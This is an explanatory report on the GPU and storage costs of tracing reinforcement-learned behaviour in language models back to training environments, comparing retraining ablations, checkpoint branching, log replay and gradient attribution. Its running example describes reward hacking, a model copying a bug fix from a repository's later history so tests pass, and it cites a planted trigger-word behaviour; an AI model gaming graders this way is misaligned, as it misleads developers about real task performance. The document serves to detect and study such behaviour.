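# The compute and storage costs of tracing reinforcement-learned behaviour to its training environments: retraining versus gradient attribution

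## What does it mean to trace a learned behaviour to a training environment, and what has to be paid for?

Training-data attribution is the study of how much each part of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, the parts that matter most are often the environments, which supply training tasks and use a program or another model to score the attempts. Developers train large models on many environments at once, and the finished model sometimes shows unwanted behaviour. A developer who knows which environment caused it can fix the scoring there or drop the environment. Identifying the environment takes computing time and storage. The two main methods, retraining without the suspect environment and estimating its effect from gradients, use these in quite different proportions.

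### How a run on many environments works

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives tasks to a model that has usually already learned to predict a very large body of text. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, list typical tasks such as fixing a bug in a code repository so that the tests pass, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a booking site, and building a pivot table in a copy of a spreadsheet program. The environment determines what actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them, and a grader checks the result.

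A training step begins with a batch of tasks drawn from the environments. The model attempts each task several times, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. One complete attempt is a rollout. The grader gives every rollout a reward, and the training algorithm compares the rewards of rollouts that attempted the same task. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the result of this comparison is a number called the advantage:

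A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Suppose the model tries a task four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6.

The algorithm then updates the weights. For each rollout, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how a slight increase in that parameter would change the rollout's log-probability. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage, sums the results over the batch and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the sum. This makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model, which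 is why researchers call the process online.

When all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least two or three per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This matters for tracing because an environment can supply a large share of the rollouts and still have little effect on what the model learns, if the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds there.

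A grader can reward unwanted behaviour. A model asked to fix a bug may find the repository's later history and copy the fix from it. The tests pass, so the model receives a high reward, and the update strengthens its habit of looking for the answer instead of working it out. This is reward hacking, and the same interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. If the model later searches for leaked answers in unrelated work, its developer would like to know where it learned to do this.

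The number of tasks in an "environment" varies. Some computer-use environments support hundreds, while a coding environment often has only one, so a developer with thousands of coding containers has to group them into sources before asking which source caused a behaviour. Below, "environment" means such a source.

### The counterfactual question

To say that environment e taught a behaviour is to make a claim about a run that did not happen. Write B(S) for the strength of the behaviour after training on a set S of environments, measured for instance as the share of test prompts on which the model shows it. Then

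effect of e = B(all environments) − B(all environments except e)

The formula doesn't specify whether leaving e out means a shorter run or a run of the same length in which the other environments fill the gap, and the two may give different answers. Redundancy is a worse problem. If two environments reward the same habit, removing either one may change almost nothing, even though removing both would eliminate the habit. The developer then has to test them as a set.

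The direct way to answer is a retraining ablation, which means running the training again without e and measuring the behaviour again. A branch takes less compute because it starts from a saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through the run) and repeats only what came after. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used retraining on a small scale to confirm a cause that Nautiyal had planted. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and gave a bonus reward to some rollouts that contained a nonsense word, so that the model learned to produce it in response to another nonsense word. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining without an equally large random set of other rollouts left it unchanged on all three. This control makes the result convincing, though the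 measure was coarse (20 test prompts) and the runs came from a closely matched setup that predated his integrity checks. An ablation measures only what the removed data added on top of everything else, and on one seed the behaviour remained at about 0.65 after the removal because a short round of supervised training had introduced it before reinforcement learning began.

Gradient attribution tries to predict the result of the ablation without running it. Its classic tool is the influence function, a first-order estimate of how a measured quantity would change if a training example's weight changed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the standard form for the removal of one example z out of n:

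f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The quantity f is the behaviour in question, expressed as something with a gradient, such as the log-probability of a typical bad response. A behaviour measured this way is called a query. The last factor, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the training loss on example z. For a rollout, this is its log-probability gradient multiplied by minus the advantage. The middle factor is the inverse of H, the Hessian or curvature matrix, which describes how the loss gradient changes as the parameters move. The formula estimates how removing z would push the weights, with a correction for curvature, and how far that push would move the behaviour. Summing the scores of all rollouts from one environment gives an estimate for the environment, assuming their effects add.

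H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a model with 300 billion parameters, H has 9 × 10²² entries, far more than anyone can store. Practical methods therefore either replace H with a smaller approximation, such as EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), or leave it out and compare gradients directly.

The derivation also assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a model that has reached that point. Language models meet neither condition. Deng and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that in deep networks the formula approximates roughly the effect of removing the example while holding the model close to where training left it, which differs from true leave-one-out retraining. In online reinforcement learning, the formula also treats all the other rollouts as fixed, but removing an environment early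 in a run changes the model that generates every later rollout, including those in the remaining environments. The influence function misses this effect, which a retraining ablation captures. Nautiyal notes that researchers have validated gradient estimators mostly on static, supervised training, so those results are weak evidence of how well the estimators work for online reinforcement learning.

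### Paid once, paid per candidate, paid per query

The compute and storage needed for either method have three parts, and which part is largest depends on how many environments might have produced the behaviour and how many behaviours the developer will want to trace.

Tracing requires some storage and computation only once per training run. The developer has to keep the rollouts, their rewards and some checkpoints, and for gradient attribution may also fit an approximation to the curvature. Keeping the rollouts is easy to neglect. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes of the text (short fingerprints from which nobody can recover the original), so he had to generate new rollouts from a saved checkpoint for his analysis of single rollouts.

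Other compute and storage needs grow with the number of candidates. Retraining needs at least one separate run for each candidate environment or set of environments. Gradient attribution treats individual rollouts as the candidates and needs a gradient for each. Computing these gradients takes a candidate pass, which is one forward and backward computation over every training rollout. The pass takes the same compute whether those rollouts came from five environments or five hundred.

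The remaining work recurs with every query. A model retrained without environment e can be used to study any behaviour, so once the ablated models exist, a new query requires only running them on a new set of test prompts. Gradient attribution requires computing the query's gradient, which takes little compute, and comparing it with the gradient of every rollout. A developer who did not save the rollout gradients has to repeat the candidate pass, although one pass can cover several queries if they are known in advance. If the developer saves compressed gradients in a projected-gradient store, the pass only has to run once, but the store takes up space.

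### The reference case

We need a common example and common units to compare these compute and storage requirements. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train these models. We measure storage in bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes.

A forward pass, which turns input tokens into predictions, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A training update takes about 6, because it also includes a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes how the loss depends on the intermediate values as well as on the weights. These rules of thumb leave out the part of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier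 ones) that takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, so they are somewhat low for long rollouts.

The reference case is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 300 billion parameters for every token. It trains on 50 environments and 5 million rollouts of 8,000 tokens each. All figures for this case are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured in a real run.

The rollouts contain 5 million × 8,000 = 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Sampling them takes 2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, and updating on each of them once takes three times as much, 7.2 × 10²² FLOP. The assumed GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The assumed throughput is 40% of peak during updates, when the GPU can process all the tokens of a rollout in parallel, and 10% during sampling, when the model produces tokens one at a time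 and the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Updates then take 1.8 × 10⁸ seconds, or 50,000 GPU-hours. Sampling takes 2.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 67,000 GPU-hours, which is more than half of the total time even though sampling is only a quarter of the arithmetic.

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the whole run costs about $350,000. A larger run with ten times as many rollouts, each four times as long, multiplies all the totals by 40.

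| | Reference case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 5 million | 50 million |
| Tokens per rollout | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Tokens in total | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Sampling, FLOP | 2.4 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²³ |
| Updates, FLOP | 7.2 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Sampling, GPU-hours | 67,000 | 2.7 million |
| Updates, GPU-hours | 50,000 | 2.0 million |
| Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | $350,000 | $14 million |

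The sampling figure is the least certain of these. If sampling ran at 20% of peak, the reference run would cost about $250,000; at 5%, it would cost about $550,000. The totals exclude the machines that run the environments, any language models used as graders, failed runs and staff.

Real runs at the largest laboratories may well exceed both cases. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, according to Barber and Denain. A rollout in the reference case costs 7 cents, so reaching that figure would take about 34,000 attempts at each task.

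Retraining without one of 50 equally large environments repeats 49/50 of the run, including sampling, and costs about $343,000. Doing this for each environment in turn costs about $17 million. A candidate pass covers all 50 environments at once, using saved rollouts instead of sampling new ones. It does the same computation as the updates, which takes about 50,000 GPU-hours and costs about $150,000. However, it only estimates the effect of each environment, which retraining would measure.

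### How firm the prices are

Three dollars an hour is a fair middle value for renting an H100 in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The reference run costs about $320,000 at the completed-rental price and $412,000 at the advertised median.

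GPU rental prices change quickly, however. The H100 rate on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. But over a longer period, the composite price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

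Large developers mostly rent on long contracts or own their chips, and contract prices have been lower but rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, which include the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). GPU-hours are therefore a more stable unit than dollars, and anyone with a different price can rescale the dollar figures. GPU prices hardly affect the comparison between retraining and a candidate pass, since both run on the same chips, but they do affect whether storing gradients is cheaper than computing them again.

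Storage prices vary less. The reference case assumes $20 per terabyte-month, the rate for standard storage in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* ($0.020 per gigabyte-month). Finout's *cloud storage pricing comparison* lists Amazon at $0.023 per gigabyte-month and Microsoft's Azure at $0.018. Archive storage costs as little as a twentieth as much as standard storage, but it suits data that developers seldom read, and a gradient store is useful only if they can search it.

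At this price, the text of the rollouts costs about $3 a month to store, since 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens at 4 bytes each take up 0.16 TB. One uncompressed gradient has 300 billion entries and, at 2 bytes per entry, takes up 600 gigabytes. Five million of them would fill 3 million TB and cost $60 million a month, many times the price of the run that produced them, so any store of gradients has to compress them drastically.

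### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain multiple parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The number of parameters active for any one token is therefore smaller than the model's total number of parameters.

Computation scales with the number of active parameters. If only 30 billion of the reference model's 300 billion parameters were active, sampling and updates would each need a tenth of the FLOP, and the run would cost about $35,000 at the same utilisation. Utilisation would probably be lower, since tokens have to travel between the GPUs that hold different experts. The cost of ablations and candidate passes would fall by the same factor.

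The size of a gradient scales with the total parameter count. Each token uses only a few experts, but the 8,000 tokens of a rollout can together use most of them, and the rollout's gradient has an entry for every parameter that any of its tokens used. It can still take up close to 600 gigabytes before compression. The compute needed to compress gradients and approximate curvature also depends largely on the total parameter count, so it is larger relative to a retraining run than it is in a dense model.

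## What does one reinforcement learning run cost, and what does branching from a checkpoint save?

A retraining ablation repeats all or part of a training run, so its cost depends on the cost of the original run. In the reference case, the original run uses 117,000 GPU-hours, which cost $350,000. These figures depend on assumed chip speeds, and published accounts of real runs help show how reliable they are.

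### What developers have published

The fullest account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using maths, coding and logic problems. This took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips (an H100 variant for the Chinese market) about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 512 rollouts, for a total of 5.3 million. The second, R1, also went through supervised training. Its reinforcement learning took the same number of H800s about 80 hours, and preparing its fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

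DeepSeek reported in the supplement to its Nature paper that training R1 cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. The training used 147,000 GPU-hours, which works out to $2 per GPU-hour. At the reference price of $3, it would cost $441,000.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a similar price for a model with 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active. The full reinforcement learning run finished within three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, equivalent to about $530,000 in rental costs. Three full weeks would be 258,000 GPU-hours, again at roughly $2 each.

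Small models can use just as much GPU time. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to study how performance grows with compute. One run of an 8-billion-parameter model took 100,000 of those hours. A run of a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters took half as many for almost the same number of steps, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to GPU-hours. The study also included leave-one-out runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. These runs each left out a component of the training recipe rather than an environment, but they show that a large laboratory is willing to run this kind of experiment.

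For *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company Prime Intellect trained a model of just over 100 billion parameters on 480 H200 chips. A step with 4,096 rollouts took about 1,500 seconds, or about 200 GPU-hours across the 480 chips. The whole project, including supervised training and several ablations, used a 512-chip cluster for two months.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on a model with a trillion parameters (35 billion active), describes the largest job covered here, which ran on 4,864 GB300 chips. One day on that many chips is about 117,000 GPU-hours, as much as the entire reference case.

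In the table, ≈ marks a figure calculated from the developer's other numbers or, for the reference case, from its assumptions. The other figures are the developers' own.

| Run | Parameters (active) | GPUs | Duration | GPU-hours | Cost | Steps or rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 300B (all) | H100 class | — | ≈117,000 | ≈$350,000 | 5 million rollouts |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 671B (37B) | 512 H800 | 198 hours | ≈101,000 | ≈$203,000 | 10,400 steps, ≈5.3 million rollouts |
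| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 | 671B (37B) | 512 H800 | 80 hours | ≈41,000 | ≈$82,000 | 1,700 steps in the second stage |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 456B (46B) | 512 H800 | under 3 weeks | up to ≈258,000 | $530,000 | — |
| Khatri and colleagues, dense | 8B (all) | GB200 | — | 100,000 | — | 7,400 steps |
| Khatri and colleagues, mixture of experts | 16 experts (17B) | GB200 | — | 50,000 | — | 7,100 steps |
| *INTELLECT-3* | over 100B | 480 H200 | 1,500 seconds per step | ≈200 per step | — | 4,096 rollouts per step |
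| Microsoft AI, largest job | 1T (35B) | 4,864 GB300 | — | ≈117,000 per day | — | up to 12,000 rollouts per batch |

The developers' dollar figures are GPU-hours multiplied by a market rental price, so they may differ from what the developers paid. Outsiders' comparisons are rougher. When a project has not published its GPU-hours, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) infers them from the project's training scripts and settings, then applies the rental prices of 28 April 2026, which were $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for an H100. These estimates probably leave out GPU-hours lost to crashes and restarts.

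### Is the reference case too cheap?

R1-Zero's run had about as many rollouts and GPU-hours as the reference case, but the model used only an eighth as many parameters per token. The run took nearly seven times the roughly 15,000 GPU-hours it should have needed with the reference case's chip speeds and 8,000 tokens per rollout.

Longer rollouts may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If they averaged 16,000 tokens, the expected figure would double and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 3.3. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to use chips less efficiently. After more than 20 optimisations, Microsoft AI reached about 20% of peak speed when pre-training its model, while the reference case assumes 40% for updates.

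The *INTELLECT-3* figures are consistent with this. Each rollout took about 176 GPU-seconds, compared with 84 in the reference case, even though the model was about a third of the size. Rollouts could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

So $350,000 is more likely to be too low than too high. If a dense model with 300 billion parameters fell short of its assumed speed by as much as R1-Zero seems to have, the run would cost about $2.3 million. This figure is pessimistic because a dense model has no traffic between experts.

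The newest models probably also train for much longer. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its base model's pre-training compute, and they cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. The larger case, at $14 million, may therefore be the better guide to what it would cost a leading laboratory to repeat a run.

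### Where the GPU-hours go

The time in a run goes to sampling, scoring, updating the weights, and waiting for tools and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where the model's code can run without affecting anything else. DeepSeek's training system has separate modules for sampling, each of the two kinds of scoring, and the weight updates.

Copies of the model on inference servers first sample the rollouts. If scoring needs a reward model (a model trained to predict how good a response is), that model then processes each finished rollout. DeepSeek's system also runs a reference model, an earlier copy of the model in training, so that the algorithm can penalise large departures from it. Processing existing text is much faster than generating it. In the reference case, running a model as large as the trained one over every rollout once would add about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 14%.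 *INTELLECT-3* used a much smaller judge model, with 7 billion parameters, to recheck maths answers that a simpler program had marked wrong. Running a judge of that size over every rollout in the reference case would add fewer than 400 GPU-hours. Judges that write out their reasoning use more compute because they also have to sample tokens.

Running code and comparing answers uses ordinary processors, but the GPUs may sit idle until this finishes. DeepSeek found this step slow enough to schedule it alongside sampling. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once to test the model's programs. It first tried standard container-management software, which took up to 2.5 seconds per command under heavy load. Software engineering tasks allowed up to 200 turns, so this overhead could have added more than eight minutes to one rollout. Prime Intellect built its own system to avoid the delay.

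Outside services can also affect the cost. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a small run that trained a model to do research with a search tool. The run took 750 GPU-hours on older A100 chips and cost about $1,700, including $180 for calls to outside models or services. The paper notes that GPU-hours in such a run depend partly on how quickly the search tool responds.

The best published evidence on the overall split between sampling and updates is how developers divide their chips. *INTELLECT-3* used 44 machines for sampling and 16 for updates, so sampling had 73% of the chips. In Microsoft AI's largest job, sampling had 84%. The reference case assumes 57%. These are allocations, not measured working times, and the developer also pays for the time sampling chips spend waiting, running evaluations and producing rollouts that never reach an update.

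The reference case assumes that updates take 50,000 GPU-hours. If updates make up the same share of the run's GPU-hours as they did of the chips used for *INTELLECT-3*, the whole run takes 188,000 GPU-hours and costs about $560,000. With Microsoft AI's split, it takes 317,000 GPU-hours and costs $950,000.

### Why long agentic rollouts make sampling dearer

To write a token, a model needs intermediate results for all the earlier ones. Inference servers keep these in memory to avoid recomputing them. Longer rollouts take up more memory, so a chip can work on fewer of them at once. The chip still has to fetch the model's weights for each round of tokens, so each fetch produces fewer tokens. Microsoft AI names this memory as the main bottleneck for single responses, which could reach 128,000 tokens.

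Long rollouts also vary more in length. If the trainer waits for a complete batch, most of the sampling chips are idle while the last few rollouts finish. Prime Intellect started new rollouts as soon as others ended and loaded new weights into the servers while rollouts were in progress. Without these mid-rollout updates, each step took more than twice as long.

In agentic tasks, generation pauses while tools run. When a tool replies, the server needs its intermediate results from the earlier part of the rollout, and if it has deleted them, it must reread that text. If this happened at every turn, a rollout that grows steadily to 32,000 tokens over 50 turns would require reading about 800,000 tokens. Microsoft AI's servers still had the results for 97–98% of such text in memory. Its agentic rollouts often had long inputs and short responses, so sampling involved more reading than writing.

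Finally, developers discard many rollouts before the update, which adds to the compute used for sampling but not for updates. Microsoft AI tried each task 16 times and dropped it if the success rate fell outside 5–80%. It then sampled a full group of 128 attempts for each remaining task and filtered again. Both Microsoft AI and Prime Intellect also discarded rollouts generated by weights that were too many versions old, and long rollouts are the most likely to be discarded for this reason.

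### The cost of a branch

If the whole run cost C and had already used a fraction f of that cost at the checkpoint where the branch starts, then

cost of branch = (1 − f) · C

For the reference case with f = 0.8, this is 0.2 × $350,000 = $70,000, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. One branch for each of the 50 environments would cost $3.5 million, compared with about $17 million for full reruns. The original run can serve as the comparison because it continued from the same checkpoint with all environments included. However, several branches may be needed because runs also differ by chance.

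It's important to measure f in compute, not in training steps. R1-Zero was 79% of the way through its steps when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length and the average response became much longer. If each later step used twice as much compute as an earlier one, the last 21% of the steps used about 35% of the run's compute. Microsoft AI raised its limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a branch from late in that run would also use more compute than the step count suggests.

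The formula leaves out any later training. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, for science and maths, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety. It then combined them through supervised training on their rollouts and a short final round of reinforcement learning. To learn how an environment in one specialist's run affected the finished model, a developer would have to repeat both of those later stages as well.

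### What the developer has to save

A checkpoint used for branching must include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Most developers use a version of the optimiser Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Storing these in 32-bit precision takes 8 bytes per parameter, and a 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4 more. For 300 billion parameters this comes to 3.6 TB per checkpoint, which costs $72 a month at the reference storage price.

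Ten checkpoints spread over the run would take up 36 TB and cost $720 a month to store. This estimate could be low, because *INTELLECT-3* mentions "multi-terabyte checkpoints" for a model a third of the size. Even at twice the price, a year of storage would cost about $17,000, much less than one branch would cost.

Saving only the weights in 16-bit precision reduces a checkpoint to 0.6 TB, which costs $12 a month to store. But the optimiser then has to rebuild its averages after the restart, which could itself change the result. The original run would no longer be a fair comparison, so the developer would need a second branch that keeps all the environments. That branch would cost $70,000, more than dropping the optimiser state saves in storage.

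Branching from a checkpoint also requires some smaller records. Prime Intellect's system sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard by how often the model has solved them, and uses these categories to choose what to train on next. Without these records, a branch would receive a different mix of tasks. DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 steps, so a branch from any step in between also needs the older weights used as the reference.

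Saved checkpoints also help the developer decide where to branch. Running 1,000 test prompts on one checkpoint, with 8,000-token answers, would take about 13 GPU-hours and cost $40 in the reference case. Testing ten checkpoints would cost $400 and show roughly when the behaviour appeared, and therefore which branch points are too late. It would not identify the environment.

### What a late branch misses

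A late branch cannot reveal what the model learned from the environment before the branch point, because the original run and the branch both continue from weights that already contain that learning.

Suppose that in the first third of the run, a coding environment taught the model to copy bug fixes from a repository's later history. By the time the run is 80% complete, the model may succeed at almost every task there. The advantages are then zero, so the environment no longer changes the model. Removing it then would not change the behaviour, even though the environment had taught all of it.

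If the behaviour weakens in the branch, the environment was helping to sustain it during the last fifth of the run, but a different environment may have produced it originally.

Microsoft AI had a related problem when small numerical errors caused training to collapse. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help, because the instability had entered the weights many steps earlier. A learned habit differs from a numerical fault, but both can be present well before anyone notices them.

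Branching from a late checkpoint works best for an environment added late in the run. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A branch from step 1,300 could remove all of that reward's direct influence while repeating less than a quarter of the stage's steps. Developers who add a risky environment near the end of a run, and save a checkpoint just before, can test its effect with little extra compute.

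### Replaying logged rollouts

If the developer has kept the rollouts, the branch can train on those instead of sampling new ones. It goes through the original batches in order and leaves out the rollouts from the suspect environment. It also doesn't need to run the scoring, sandboxes or tools again.

| Start of branch | New rollouts | Logged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0 (whole run) | 117,000 GPU-hours, $350,000 | 50,000 GPU-hours, $150,000 |
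| f = 0.5 | 58,000 GPU-hours, $175,000 | 25,000 GPU-hours, $75,000 |
| f = 0.8 | 23,000 GPU-hours, $70,000 | 10,000 GPU-hours, $30,000 |
| f = 0.9 | 12,000 GPU-hours, $35,000 | 5,000 GPU-hours, $15,000 |

These figures ignore the 2% saving from leaving out one of 50 equally large environments. Replay saves 57% in the reference case because sampling uses 57% of the GPU-hours. If the chips were split between sampling and training as in Microsoft AI's largest job, a branch with new rollouts from f = 0.8 would cost $190,000, while replay would still cost $30,000.

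Replay answers a different question from an ordinary branch, because a model training without the environment would have produced other rollouts.

Replay also becomes less reliable as it goes on. Training algorithms compare the probability that the current model gives each token with the probability it had when the rollout was sampled. When the two differ too much, the token is a poor guide to how the current model should change. Prime Intellect's algorithm ignores a token if the ratio of the two is below 0.5 or above 5. At the start of a replay, the ratios are the same as in the original run, but they drift as the new model diverges from the old one, and the algorithm may have to ignore more of the data. Replay is therefore likely to work better for a short branch than for a whole run.

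The log must contain those original probabilities as well as the text and rewards. At 4 bytes per token, they double the storage from 0.16 to 0.32 TB, which costs about $6 a month. If the algorithm scales advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch, as Khatri and colleagues do, the developer also has to recalculate the advantages after removing an environment.

A cheaper option is supervised training on a sample of the logged rollouts. Microsoft AI did this to restart runs after a collapse or move them to a newer base model, and found that about a million reasoning traces were enough to match the performance of the model that produced them. It could also filter out traces that showed reward hacking. In the reference case, training once on a million rollouts would take 10,000 GPU-hours and cost $30,000, the same as a replay from f = 0.8, but it would start from the model before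 any reinforcement learning. Training twice, with and without the suspect environment's rollouts, would cost $60,000. However, Microsoft AI used only successful traces and was trying to preserve abilities, so its result does not show that this method would reproduce the unwanted behaviour or identify its cause.

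## How many retraining runs does a trustworthy answer need?

A developer with several suspects needs a branch for each, and has to repeat every branch because runs differ by chance. These numbers multiply:

cost = (environments tested × seeds + control runs) × cost of one run

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Researchers also use the word for one independent repeat of a training run, which is its meaning in the formula. The developer compares the ablations with control runs, which keep all the environments.

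The table shows three plans for the reference case with three seeds each. It again ignores the 2% saving from each removal.

| What the developer tests | Ablation runs | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost of three control runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 50 environments, from the start | 150 | 17.5 million | $53 million | $1.05 million |
| Each of 50 environments, branching at 80% | 150 | 3.5 million | $10.5 million | $210,000 |
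| Five suspects, branching at 80% | 15 | 350,000 | $1.05 million | $210,000 |

The original run can serve as one of the controls, and all the environments can share the same controls. If the ablated runs train on fewer rollouts, the developer may also want runs that leave out a random set of the same size, as Nautiyal did. Three of these runs would add $210,000.

Published experiments of this kind are far smaller. For *LatentGym* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three of four game-like environments for about 650 steps, once for each environment they left out, to test how well it would do in the missing one. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of agent tasks by supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from each. This took 160 GPU-hours per source, or about 15,200 in total.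 They ran each test task three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in testing but not in training.

Training on each environment alone takes much less compute than leaving each one out in turn. In the reference case, 50 runs, one per environment, would together use about as much compute as one full run. They would show which environments can produce the behaviour on their own. In the full mixture, though, a different environment may have produced it first, or several may have produced it together.

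### Why one run per environment is not enough

Nautiyal trained his 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings, and the planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If a developer had obtained the first result with all environments and the second after removing one, the removal would seem to have lowered the rate by 60 percentage points, though chance alone can produce that difference.

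Researchers met this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports training a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings and splitting the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016, meaning that chance alone should rarely produce such a large difference). In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm on a similar task and got p = 0.031.

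Using the same seed for the runs with and without the environment doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles and measured failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted that its answer was wrong. In one experiment, they kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the program split each batch, which affects how the computer rounds its sums but not the underlying mathematics. Across six such configurations, failure disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Repeating a run with the same configuration gave exactly the same result all five times.

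Removing an environment changes the batches, so runs with and without it will diverge even if they share a seed. Feng and colleagues found that a different type of GPU can change the model's output from the first training step. The developer should therefore run the controls and ablations on the same hardware with the same settings.

A statistical test on one model's answers can't detect variation between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times on the same objective, and one behavioural measure came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, but the effect was negative in the second run and positive in the other two.

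### Calculating the number of runs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a change of a given size. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on reinforcement learning with a few GPUs, uses the standard formula:

n per arm = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

An arm is a group of runs trained in the same environments, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the change the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size Δ.

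Nautiyal's three results have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2, the developer needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.04 ≈ 35.3 runs per arm, which rounds up to 36. Detecting a change of 0.5 takes 6 runs per arm. In the reference case, testing one environment with branches from 80% would take 72 branches and cost $5.0 million for the smaller change, or 12 branches and $840,000 for the larger one. With three runs per arm, the change would have to be about 0.7 to have the same chance of detection.

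The standard deviation must come from independent runs. Verma warns against using variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, because neither measures how much the result would change if the developer trained again.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 0.3 runs from 0.16 to above 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for a share between 0 and 1. The number of runs needed, estimated at 36, could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to about 100.

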